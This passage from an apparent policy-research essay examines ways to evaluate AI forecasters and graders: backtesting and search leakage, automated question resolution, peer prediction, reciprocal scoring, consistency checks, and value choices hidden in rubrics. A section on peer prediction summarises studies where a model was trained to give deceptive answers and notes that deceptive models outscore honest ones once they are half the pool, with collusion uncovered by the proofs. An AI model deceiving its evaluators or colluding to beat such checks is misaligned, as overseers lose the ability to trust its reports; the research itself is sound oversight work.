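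People dispute how often this problem arises in practice. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that conditional markets measure statistical association rather than cause, even when the market makes the decision. In one of the post's examples, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin attracts the higher bids and refund bets on the other. A bidder should pay more for B, because if B always lands tails, others will probably find out and the bidder will get a refund. When Bolton Bailey ran a version of this as a real market, people bid far more for B than for A.

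Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the distortion occurs only when new information comes after the forecasts and is then used in the decision. Organisers can avoid this by announcing the moment of decision shortly beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. This seems right for a company board that can decide at a fixed hour, but it is harder for a legislature, which may debate a bill for months while news arrives and members learn things in private. If an official asks a grader about a bill long before the vote, legislators may decide using information that the forecast lacked, so the forecast is open to the distortion.

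Forecasters may also have a reason to misreport when their forecasts affect which option is chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 percent chance. An expert who thinks A's real chance is 70 percent earns a reward for correcting the forecast only if the manager hires A, and so has a reason to push B's forecast down. Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reward honest forecasts for every option only if every option has some chance of selection. The organiser can then divide each score by that chance, so the score for an option with a 5 percent chance of selection is multiplied by twenty if that option is chosen. The largest possible payout grows without limit as the chance of selection shrinks.

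*Replication Markets* (2020) applies the same idea to bets on whether scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Repeating every study would cost too much, so a lottery picks a few, for example 5 percent, and the organisers scale up the payoffs on those. An agency could similarly have an AI grader forecast the results of a hundred proposed small programmes, then pick five at random for a thorough evaluation. It would still have to carry out or pilot some programmes that the grader rated poorly, to learn whether those low grades were right.

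For the 72-hour rule, the state could randomise parts of the law, such as which reports get a follow-up inspection, though it could not reasonably randomise the whole law. This would test forecasts about those parts, but the results would be imprecise because there are only a handful of large developers.

### Testing graders on the past

Researchers can avoid the wait by *backtesting*, which means asking a model to make forecasts as of a past date about events that have since happened. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, did this for judgments of research. They put evidence from before a cutoff date in an offline computing environment, had models predict what came later, and checked the predictions. The tasks included picking which of four papers would get the most citations and predicting which papers would win awards.

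Giving models tools and time to explore the evidence, instead of having them answer at once, raised accuracy on citation tasks by about 10 percentage points but made little difference on award tasks. Ye and colleagues also report that an AI reviewer of the models' working noted signs of luck or guessing in 43 percent of the runs that got the right answer. Right answers are therefore weak evidence of good reasoning unless there are many of them.

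Ye and colleagues call their benchmark "semi-verifiable" because citations and awards can be checked but are imperfect measures of an idea's quality. The cutoff for most models was January 2025 and the answers came from that November, so the newest papers had only months to collect citations. The supposedly frozen evidence also included citation counts for older papers as of October 2025, from which the models could have inferred which topics became popular after the cutoff.

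The equivalent for policy would be to give a grader the documents available in 2014 on the British probation reform and ask what would happen to reoffending. But any current model's training data probably includes reports that the reform failed, and telling the model to pretend that the year is 2014 does not remove that information.

Results can also leak through web search, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, using Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters to search for pages from before each question opened. At least one page contained major information from after that date for 71 percent of questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41 percent on Google and 55 percent on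 DuckDuckGo.

Some pages had an old publication date but newer text, and others were unchanged except for a sidebar linking to recent news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also describes a page dated January 2024 that mentions a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. A model can even learn an outcome from what a page omits. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 without mentioning a war, the model can infer that no war took place.

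El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on 93 questions for which the answer had leaked. An AI model given leak-free pages had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. When given pages with strong leaks, it scored 0.108. An evaluator who trusted the date filter would have mistaken a forecaster with almost no skill on these questions for a good one. Leaks were also more common for older questions. About 46 percent of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27 percent for 2025. This is a problem for policy because the cases with known long-term outcomes are old.

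Research groups now combine several defences. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that combines a date filter on searches, a language model that checks the results for leaks, data tools that return nothing dated after the cutoff, and a block on the websites used to resolve the questions. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of the web saved before the outcome. Neither approach removes what a model learned in training.

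### How much does memory inflate a score?

A common check for leaked training data compares a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which auditors usually read as leakage. The likely reason is that a model has more legitimate information about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later.

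Zhang and Stadie also show that a small leak can matter a lot. Suppose a model's honest forecast would be 0.3 and the event happened, for a Brier score of 0.49. A faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.65, and the score falls to about 0.12. In general, if leaked information moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, the squared error falls by a share of

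w(2 − w)

Half the leak therefore gives 75 percent of the improvement that complete memorisation would. The improvement is largest where a forecast made without the leak would have been badly wrong. A backtest thus overstates a model's skill most on surprising policy failures, the cases from which officials would otherwise learn most about its judgment.

Measuring the inflation requires information from outside the backtest. One method looks for a jump in error at the model's knowledge cutoff, since error should rise gradually if there is no leakage. Another compares the model with an older one whose training ended before any of the events. This assumes that, without leakage, both models' accuracy would change in the same way over time. On leading models, these methods found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff and no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged,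 though they can miss small effects. The first method would be harder to use for policies, because their results emerge over years in audits and news reports instead of on a single day.

### Letting AI systems write and resolve the questions

The surest way to avoid leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as the benchmark ForecastBench does. If each event's true probability is 0.7, such a test needs about 660 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing that forecasts of 0.7 are better than forecasts of 0.6. People can rarely write and check that many, so researchers such as Vivalt have started to automate the work.

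*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates forecasting questions from news articles and company forecasts. AI agents with web access suggest rough questions, and others add precise rules for resolving them. Further agents rate whether each question is interesting, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically, and the system keeps only those with the top rating on all three. It wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, of which more than a third concerned regulation or government policy. Web access mattered because models without it wrote plausible but invalid questions, such as whether a space mission would launch in 2025 when its operators had already postponed it to 2026.

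Experienced forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions that had passed the automated checks. They accepted about 75 percent, called 17 percent trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8 percent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question by searching for the answer, and a fourth running Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreement. An expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. The system had answered two of these wrongly and should have annulled another two. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 9.8 percent.

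The system was weakest on ambiguous cases. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, and the system had caught only one of them. Across all 1,499 questions, the Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. In two of the three annulled cases, the named source did not publish the figure the question needed, and the same could easily happen with New York's annual summaries. In the third, a government shutdown had stopped data collection.

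Questions written by people have similar problems. Metaculus has annulled about 8 percent of its questions, while an estimated 4 percent of the automated set need annulling. The comparison is loose, because the automated questions all resolved within about three months and the system had selected them for being easy to resolve.

Even rare mistakes in recording outcomes can distort the scores of good forecasters. Suppose a grader gives a probability of 0.95 to each of a hundred events, and all of them happen. Its Brier score should be 0.0025. If the resolver wrongly records two of the events as "no", the score rises to 0.0205, about eight times as high. The same two errors would raise the score of a grader that gave 0.7 each time only from 0.090 to 0.098. An agency should therefore have a person check the questions on which a confident grader appears to have been wrong, along with a random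 sample of the rest.

Keeping the resolver separate from the grader also helps. El Lahib and colleagues used the same model to detect leaks and to make forecasts, and they acknowledge that it could misread a page the same way both times. Vivalt kept forecasts hidden from the reviewers who decided whether a published result matched a question. With the reporting law, a resolver that had seen the grader's forecast might be more likely to count a borderline event as an "incident".

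### From a short record to a long forecast

A good record on questions that resolve within months is evidence that a grader can find relevant facts, weigh them and state sensible probabilities. Bosse and colleagues found that stronger models had better (lower) Brier scores on their questions, 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro against 0.179 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always giving the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability would have scored about 0.21. If a grader can't beat that simple rule over three months, officials have little reason to trust its ten-year forecasts.

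But small errors that barely affect a short-term score can grow over time. Suppose an event has a 5 percent chance each quarter, and a grader puts it at 2 percent. On quarterly questions, the grader's average Brier score is only 0.0009 worse than a perfect forecaster's, and it would take more than 1,600 independent questions to detect the difference reliably. Over ten years, the event has an 87 percent chance of happening at least once, while the grader's estimate implies 55 percent.

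Accuracy may also fall as the world changes. The longer after training a question resolved, the worse Zhang and Stadie's models did relative to human crowds. An evaluator can test for this by asking similar questions at horizons of three months, one year and three years. If accuracy falls steadily as the horizon lengthens, the short-term score overstates long-term accuracy.

A long track record also has to come from the same grader that officials are using. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes lists of promising topics that its developers sealed and timestamped, with verdicts due at the end of 2028. An audit in October 2026 found that none of the first four lists came from exactly the method in the published benchmark, so the developers had to make new bets with the right version. By the time a ten-year forecast resolves, the language model that made it will be long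 out of date. An agency can at least save the model version, the prompt and the evidence with each forecast, then check whether newer models make similar forecasts from the same material.

By spring 2028, New York officials could know whether a grader had correctly forecast the number of incident reports, their timeliness and the publication of the first summary. If those forecasts were badly wrong, officials should discount the grader's forecast for 2036. If they were right, officials could rely on the grader more for planning the office's work, but its forecast for 2036 would still depend on whether reporting prevents disasters, which the earlier forecasts would not have tested.

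## Can graders be scored without any known outcome?

When the outcome won't be known in time, evaluators can compare a grader's judgments with those of other people or models. Economists and computer scientists have designed several ways to do this, originally to get honest answers from human reviewers and forecasters. A simpler check, which needs no second judge, is to look for contradictions among the grader's own answers.

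### Peer prediction

Rewarding two judges whenever they agree, the obvious method, discourages them from reporting unusual opinions. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, show why with an example about product reviews that also applies to policy proposals. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a reviewer gets a favourable impression of a good proposal 85 percent of the time and of a bad one 45 percent of the time. A reviewer with an unfavourable impression should still think there is a 54 percent chance that a second reviewer has a favourable one. If the organiser rewards agreement, the first reviewer does better by falsely reporting a favourable impression.

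*Peer prediction* pays for how well one report predicts another. The organiser uses the first report to calculate the probability that the second will be favourable, which is 0.71 after a favourable report and 0.54 after an unfavourable one. The first reviewer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that this calculation gave to the second reviewer's actual report. A reviewer with an unfavourable impression can therefore expect:

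honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

false report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

Honesty pays better because it makes the organiser's probabilities match what the reviewer really expects.

Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an *equilibrium*, meaning each reviewer does best by being honest as long as the others are honest. The proof assumes that reviewers form their impressions independently, given the proposal's true quality. It also assumes that they and the organiser start from the same probabilities, which the organiser might estimate from past reviews.

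There are equilibria besides honest reporting, and reviewers score higher in some of them. If every reviewer reports a favourable impression regardless of what they think, each scores ln 0.71 ≈ −0.34, while honest reviewers average −0.63. To guard against this, Miller and colleagues suggest that the organiser could make reviewers fund one another's payments, so that they can't all gain by colluding, and could choose whose reports to compare only after everyone has reported.

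### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the organiser to know the starting probabilities. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this by asking each judge for a verdict and for a prediction of how many judges will give each verdict. A judge who gives verdict *k* scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of judges who gave verdict *k*, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the judges' predictions of that share. The judge's own predictions are yⱼ, and α sets how much they count. The first part, the information score, is positive when a verdict is more common than the judges predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions and is at most zero.

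Suppose 60 percent of judges call a proposal feasible, while the average prediction of that share was 45 percent. Each judge who said "feasible" gets an information score of ln(0.60 / 0.45), or about 0.29. If the average prediction for "not feasible" was 55 percent, each judge who said "not feasible" gets ln(0.40 / 0.55), or about −0.32. With α = 1, a judge who predicted 45 percent "feasible" and 55 percent "not feasible" also loses about 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction.

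The method relies on the fact that holding an opinion is some evidence that other people hold it. A judge who thinks the proposal is feasible will tend to predict more support for that view than a judge who disagrees. Each judge should therefore expect their own view to be more common than the judges predict on average, even if they expect to be in the minority. If the group is large and the judges are rational and share the same starting beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) also notes evidence that the method makes people more honest in online surveys.

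But the 0.29 is a reward for candour. It doesn't show that the 60 percent are right about the proposal.

### Predicting another group's forecast

In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers split skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same and report what they find.

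Karger and colleagues tested this on questions with known outcomes. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups and asked them to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. In one group, bonuses went to the people closest to the real outcomes, and in another to those closest to the forecasts of an expert panel. The third group's bonuses were random. Seventeen superforecasters also took part. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

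| Bonuses depended on | Central forecast | Five points of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Real outcomes (superforecasters) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against actual outcomes when measured by the central forecast. It did slightly worse on the second measure, but that measure penalises wide ranges even when they accurately reflect uncertainty, so the central forecast is the better guide.

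The experiment was an easier test than real use, because the superforecasters' bonuses depended on real outcomes. The superforecasters were probably also the expert panel, and if so, participants were predicting the answers of people who had a direct reason to be accurate. For a question that never resolves, both groups would be paid only for matching each other.

A second study, by Karger and colleagues, came closer to this. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated American COVID-19 deaths with and without each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The researchers told them to imagine each policy taking effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. This avoids the distortion that can make a helpful policy look harmful in ordinary conditional forecasts, but it makes the question impossible to resolve, because nobody can observe the imagined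 world.

The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of these rankings, including the low ones for contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. The forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

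The baseline forecasts could be checked directly, and they were far too low. The forecasters' combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the actual number was just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, and the country passed 300,000 before the end of September. The teams' rankings agreed closely, but that agreement did not reveal that the forecasts were too low.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for ranking ways to reduce catastrophic risks. These questions most need a substitute for known outcomes, and forecasters have had the least chance to build a track record on them.

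### Markets that settle themselves

A *self-resolving prediction market* uses its own last forecast in place of the outcome. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, participants arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and submit their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. A participant who changes the forecast from *p* to *q* earns

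r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

where *r* is the final forecast. For example, raising the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 earns about 0.10 if the market ends at 0.8 and loses about 0.10 if it ends at 0.3. The last few participants get a flat fee instead, because they could sway the final forecast too easily. By the time the market closes, enough people should have added their own information to wash out any earlier attempt to mislead.

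Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, whereas peer prediction can reward empty agreement. The proof assumes that participants are rational, start with the same beliefs, and each bring at least a little new information that is independent of everyone else's, given the truth.

They call for experiments to test whether self-resolving markets work in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, is sceptical and compares such a market to a bubble with no underlying value. It discusses a market on scientific replications that predicted 75 percent of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices instead. But the traders had expected real results to decide their payments, so their accuracy is no evidence that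 a self-resolving market works.

### When the judges share a false belief

Suppose a policy has a 0.7 probability of meeting its target, but two graders both forecast 0.2. Reciprocal scoring rewards each grader for matching the other, so both earn the full reward. The next table shows what happens if one changes its forecast while the other stays at 0.2. Lower is better in both columns.

| Forecast | Squared gap from the other grader | Expected Brier score |
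|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Reciprocal scoring ranks the three forecasts in exactly the wrong order. A self-resolving market has the same problem, because a grader that moved the forecast from 0.2 to the correct 0.7 would lose about 0.53 if the last participant moved it back to 0.2. Adding graders with the same false belief would make that final move more likely.

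Peer prediction can give graders who share a bias higher scores than careful readers. Suppose two graders approve every long proposal and reject every short one, and the organiser has estimated its probabilities from their past reports. Each report then predicts the other perfectly, so both graders score ln 1 = 0, the best possible score. The honest reviewers in the earlier example averaged −0.63, because careful people sometimes form different impressions of the same proposal.

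### Contradictions in a grader's own answers

*Consistency checks* ask a grader several related questions and test whether the answers can all be true together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten rules, including these:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1.
- Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.
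- If one event implies another, it can't be the more likely of the two. A disaster by 2030 can't be more likely than a disaster by 2036.
- The probability that a law passes, multiplied by the probability that it works if it passes, must equal the probability that it passes and works.

Grades can also be checked for consistency without a known outcome. If a grader scores a 72-hour reporting rule above no rule, it should score repealing that rule below keeping it, all else being equal. A bill's score also shouldn't change when someone rewords the bill without changing its meaning.

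Paleka and colleagues measure how serious a contradiction is by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the grader at its own probabilities. If the grader gives a 0.5 probability that a law will pass and 0.6 that it won't, the guaranteed profit in their betting scheme is about 0.01, which they use as the threshold for failing a check. A contradiction of the same size counts for more when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their formula gives a profit of about 0.06.

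In tests on questions with known answers, using forecasters built on several 2024 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. Consistency on some rules, such as the one about conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, while consistency on others did little to predict it, probably because some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

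Paleka and colleagues then built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent under the rules the system targeted, but not under others, and they were no more accurate. Consistency is therefore more useful as a test than as a training target. If developers train a grader to pass particular checks, evaluators will need different ones.

A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, without any assumptions about other judges, but a grader can pass and still be inaccurate. A grader that gives a policy a 0.2 chance of success and a 0.8 chance of failure is consistent even if the true chance of success is 0.7. The misleading conditional forecasts in the earlier invented example would also pass. They put the risk of an incident at 0.33 with the law and 0.18 without it. If the law has an even chance of being enacted, the overall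 risk must be 0.255, which matches the overall risk in that example.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to models' written answers. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first on its own and then after seeing another model's answer. The second model earns

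ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

A model earns ln 2, or about 0.69, if seeing its answer doubles the expert's estimated probability of what others will write. An honest, informative answer should help the expert make that prediction. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, because it only has to make predictions.

In one test of peer prediction, researchers used 37,079 questions with known answers and hid the answers from the scoring system. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in the scoring was about sixty times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B.

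Peer prediction could also tell honest models from deceptive ones when the models were more than 100 times the size of the one evaluating them. Ordinary AI graders did worse than guessing against deceptive models only 5 to 20 times their size.

The results are less encouraging for policy work. The correlation between a model's average peer-prediction score and its accuracy was 0.66 across subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It was 0.33 across other subjects, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models start from more similar beliefs in technical subjects. Policy analysis mixes technical and non-technical subjects, and the parts that are hardest to check are often the less technical ones.

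The choice of expert also mattered. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one. An ordinary seven-billion-parameter grader reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and choosing the best. Evaluators would therefore still need some known answers, and would have to hope that the expert they chose also works on questions whose answers are unknown.

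The method can fail when too many of the models are deceptive. In one test with four models, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones while they were a minority, but better once they made up half the group. A much smaller expert was less affected, though its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied pool of models and experts makes honesty close to the best strategy, even if its members start from different beliefs. But their theorems cover only a single model that deceives on its own, not several that collude.

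*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) uses a more direct form of peer review. Each model ranks a shuffled, anonymous set of answers from all the models, including its own. Rankings like these show the models' preferences, so a wrong answer could still rank first if most of the models find it persuasive.

### Graders trained on much the same text

Most of these methods were designed to stop people from lying or being lazy. An AI grader may report its assessment honestly and still be wrong, because its training data lacked good evidence or contained a popular mistake. Rewarding honesty doesn't fix such errors, and the reward affects a grader only if developers use it in training, evaluators use it to choose between models, or the grader knows about it and tries to earn it.

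The proofs for peer prediction and self-resolving markets also assume that judges' information is independent, conditional on the truth. Models trained on the same articles often make the same errors. Asking one model a hundred times doesn't help much either, and it wouldn't provide the many separate judges that the Bayesian truth serum needs.

*Reciprocal Scoring*, by Karger and colleagues, discusses a related problem: a forecaster who finds an obscure but important article may ignore it, expecting the other group to have missed it. They reply that if each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent (0.9⁵⁰). This calculation depends heavily on independence. Fifty copies of one model searching in the same way might all find the article or all miss it, so the chance that all of them miss it could be close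 to 90 percent.

An agency can reduce the problem by giving graders different evidence. For the 72-hour rule, one grader might receive records of incident reporting in aviation and another might receive records of data-breach laws. Similar forecasts from these two would be better evidence than agreement between graders that read the same file, although shared training could still mislead both.

Another option is to score the AI grader on how well it predicts the median forecast of people with good forecasting records. This brings in judges who learned about the world differently from the AI, but if the grader notices a real danger that the panel would miss, it scores higher by leaving the danger out. The agency should also ask for the grader's own forecast and have someone examine the reasons whenever the two forecasts are far apart.

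## Can a grader settle questions of value?

Suppose an AI grader accurately scores two proposals for regulating AI on safety and on how much room they leave for innovation.

| | Safety | Innovation | Total with equal weights | Total with safety 0.4, innovation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 56 |
| Proposal B | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 59 |

A wins with equal weights, and B wins once innovation counts for a little more. No fact about either proposal has changed. If *w* is the weight on safety, the ranking flips where the totals are equal:

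80w + 40(1 − w) = 50w + 65(1 − w)

This gives w = 25/55, or about 0.45. Anyone who gives safety more weight than that should prefer A. A grader can calculate this threshold, but it can't determine from the proposals whether safety should get more or less weight.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A proposal that scored 45 on safety and 35 on innovation would lose to A on both, so no weights could put it first. A compromise that scored 60 and 50 would beat A on innovation and B on safety, but it would never come first either, because at every weighting A or B has a higher total. An official who insisted on at least 55 for safety and 45 for innovation would still choose it. Adding up the scores is therefore a value judgment, since it assumes that a high score on one aim can make up for a low score on the other. Carvão and colleagues set weights only within each area of policy, so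 their instrument never combines scores for civil rights and national security into one total.

### Picking one meaning of a contested word

Weights are visible, but a grader can also make a hidden value judgment by choosing one meaning for a word in its rubric.

New York will bill large AI developers for the running costs of the office that receives their incident reports. Suppose an official asks a grader to rate the fairness of such a charge. A fair charge could be the same for every developer, or rise with a developer's revenue or with the danger its models pose. The grader returns a score of 72, and the official can't tell which meaning it used. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this *ambiguity collapse* in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. It happens when a term has several legitimate readings and the model returns a single answer without the debate through which people normally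 settle what the term means.

A definition solves only part of the problem. If the rubric defines "fair" as "in proportion to revenue", the grader no longer has to choose among meanings, but it still has to decide how far a charge can depart from that proportion before it becomes unfair.

People also often settle the meaning of words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are a special case because so many users put their questions to the same few systems and treat the polished reply as final. Unlike an agency's ruling, a model's reply has no author, and it lacks the route of appeal that a ruling usually has.

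The paper sorts the possible harms into three levels, the first of which is harm to how people reach decisions. An official who receives a score of 72 may never argue about who ought to pay, and junior analysts who never have such arguments don't learn how to conduct them. The power to decide what "fair" means also passes from officials, who answer to the public, to the company that trained the model.

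Other harms affect the answer itself. It omits the rival readings and any cases that fit none of them well, such as a non-profit laboratory with a powerful model and almost no revenue. Probably the most serious harm for policy grading is what the paper calls *normative smuggling*, in which the model's values replace the user's and the result looks like a measurement. For example, a legislator who thinks the most dangerous developers should pay the most could rely on a score that assumes the richest developers should.

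Further harms build up over time. If other departments reuse the score, the interpretation of "fair" behind it may become the default. If their graders interpret the word differently, departments may misunderstand one another. A fixed meaning can also break up a coalition whose parties may have voted for a "fair contribution" because each could interpret it in its own way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also worry, more speculatively, that people who constantly hand such questions to models will become less able to tolerate leaving them open.

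The argument is mostly conceptual, and its examples illustrate the harms but don't show how often they occur. The most relevant evidence is a test by He and colleagues, in which several judge models applied principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. In 85 percent of scenarios, the judges disagreed about what counted as humanity's benefit. He and colleagues treat this as inconsistency that tighter wording could reduce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it reflects differences between reasonable moral positions, and that unanimous judges might have been more worrying because they would have hidden the choice between those positions.

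That makes the claim hard to test, since both agreement and disagreement among models seem to support it. Giving the same scenarios to people would help. If informed people split on the cases that divide the models, the models' disagreement is more likely to be about values than to result from careless reading.

One remedy in the paper comes from content moderation, where Dave Wilner describes a system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case and sends the case to people if the verdicts differ. An official could do the same with the charge on developers, but if the model always interpreted "fair" the same way, the verdicts would agree and the case would not go to people. When someone has already identified the possible meanings, asking for a separate score on each is more reliable.

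### Choosing the categories

Values also enter before any scoring, when someone decides what to look for. A theme that isn't on the list effectively gets a weight of zero. Turobov and Coyle's test on 63 United Nations documents, which Leam describes, shows how much the themes depend on the method:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | The closest reading, including assumptions the texts left unstated |
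| A statistical model grouped words that occur together | 14 rough topics, with no supporting quotations |
| Analysts worked with a customised GPT-4 chatbot | 713 labels with quotations, which the researchers built into 12 themes |
| A script sent each document to a GPT model | 473 labels with quotations and, after merging, 9 themes |

All four methods found the main subjects, such as human rights and security, but they differed in depth, cost and how much control people had over the interpretation. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among them. A department that needs a quick map of a huge archive might reasonably choose the statistical model, while one that has to defend its conclusions in public needs quotations to support them. A department whose rules forbid sending documents to an outside company can't use either GPT method as tested.

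The study does not show that the methods are equally good. It used the experts' reading as the standard for depth, so it could not show whether a model had noticed something important that the experts missed. Even a perfect model would not settle who decides when to merge two themes. Turobov and Coyle therefore want an accountable official to approve the method. They also treat the chatbot's written instructions as a governance document. They first set out those instructions with Harding in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024).

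### Language models as judges

Court cases are one way to test what models do when a rule conflicts with a sense of justice. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether a conviction required proof that the support was aimed specifically at the crimes.

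Half of the subjects read a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and half read one that favoured overturning it. The defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the court, a difference that was meant to be legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided the case 25 times for each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant.

The largest gap appeared when the defendant was remorseful and the precedent favoured conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, and about 91 percent of the students did the same, but only about 40 percent of the judges did. Overall, GPT-4o and the students followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so people too can evidently let their values affect a decision without saying so.

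Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. Telling it to consider sympathy did not make sympathy affect its decisions. They also told it to decide as a *legal realist*, someone who believes that judges do and should look beyond the formal rule to its consequences. It still upheld the conviction and used policy arguments to defend the precedent. In twelve of fourteen reruns with other models or settings, results were also closer to the students' than to the judges'.

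In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the exercise with an ordinary car accident, using materials that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In half the cases, a firm rule required the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, a looser standard called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both people lived.

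GPT-5 reached the answer the experimenters considered correct in all 200 runs, compared with 52 percent of the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, and older models scored between 50 and 92 percent. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges this time, but the judges seemed reluctant to limit the victim's compensation. The law required the cap in 46 percent of their cases, but they applied it in 31 percent.

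The simplest argument for the models' behaviour is that a judge's job is to apply the law. A court that follows rules treats similar people alike and leaves lawmaking to elected legislators. Posner and Saran discuss Kleinberg and colleagues' (2018) study of bail decisions, which estimated that a statistical model could have cut jailing by 41.9 percent without any increase in crime. The New York judges in that study were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime.

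Legal realists reply that rules are incomplete and that good judges depart from them to avoid unjust results. Posner and Saran tend toward this view in their first study. They argue that GPT-4o decided like law students, and hardly anyone thinks law students make better judges than professionals do. This argument isn't conclusive, because students could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring irrelevant facts about a defendant. The judges' departures from the rules are also easier to defend as justice in the experiment where they compensated a badly injured person in full than in the one where they went easier on a war criminal who apologised.

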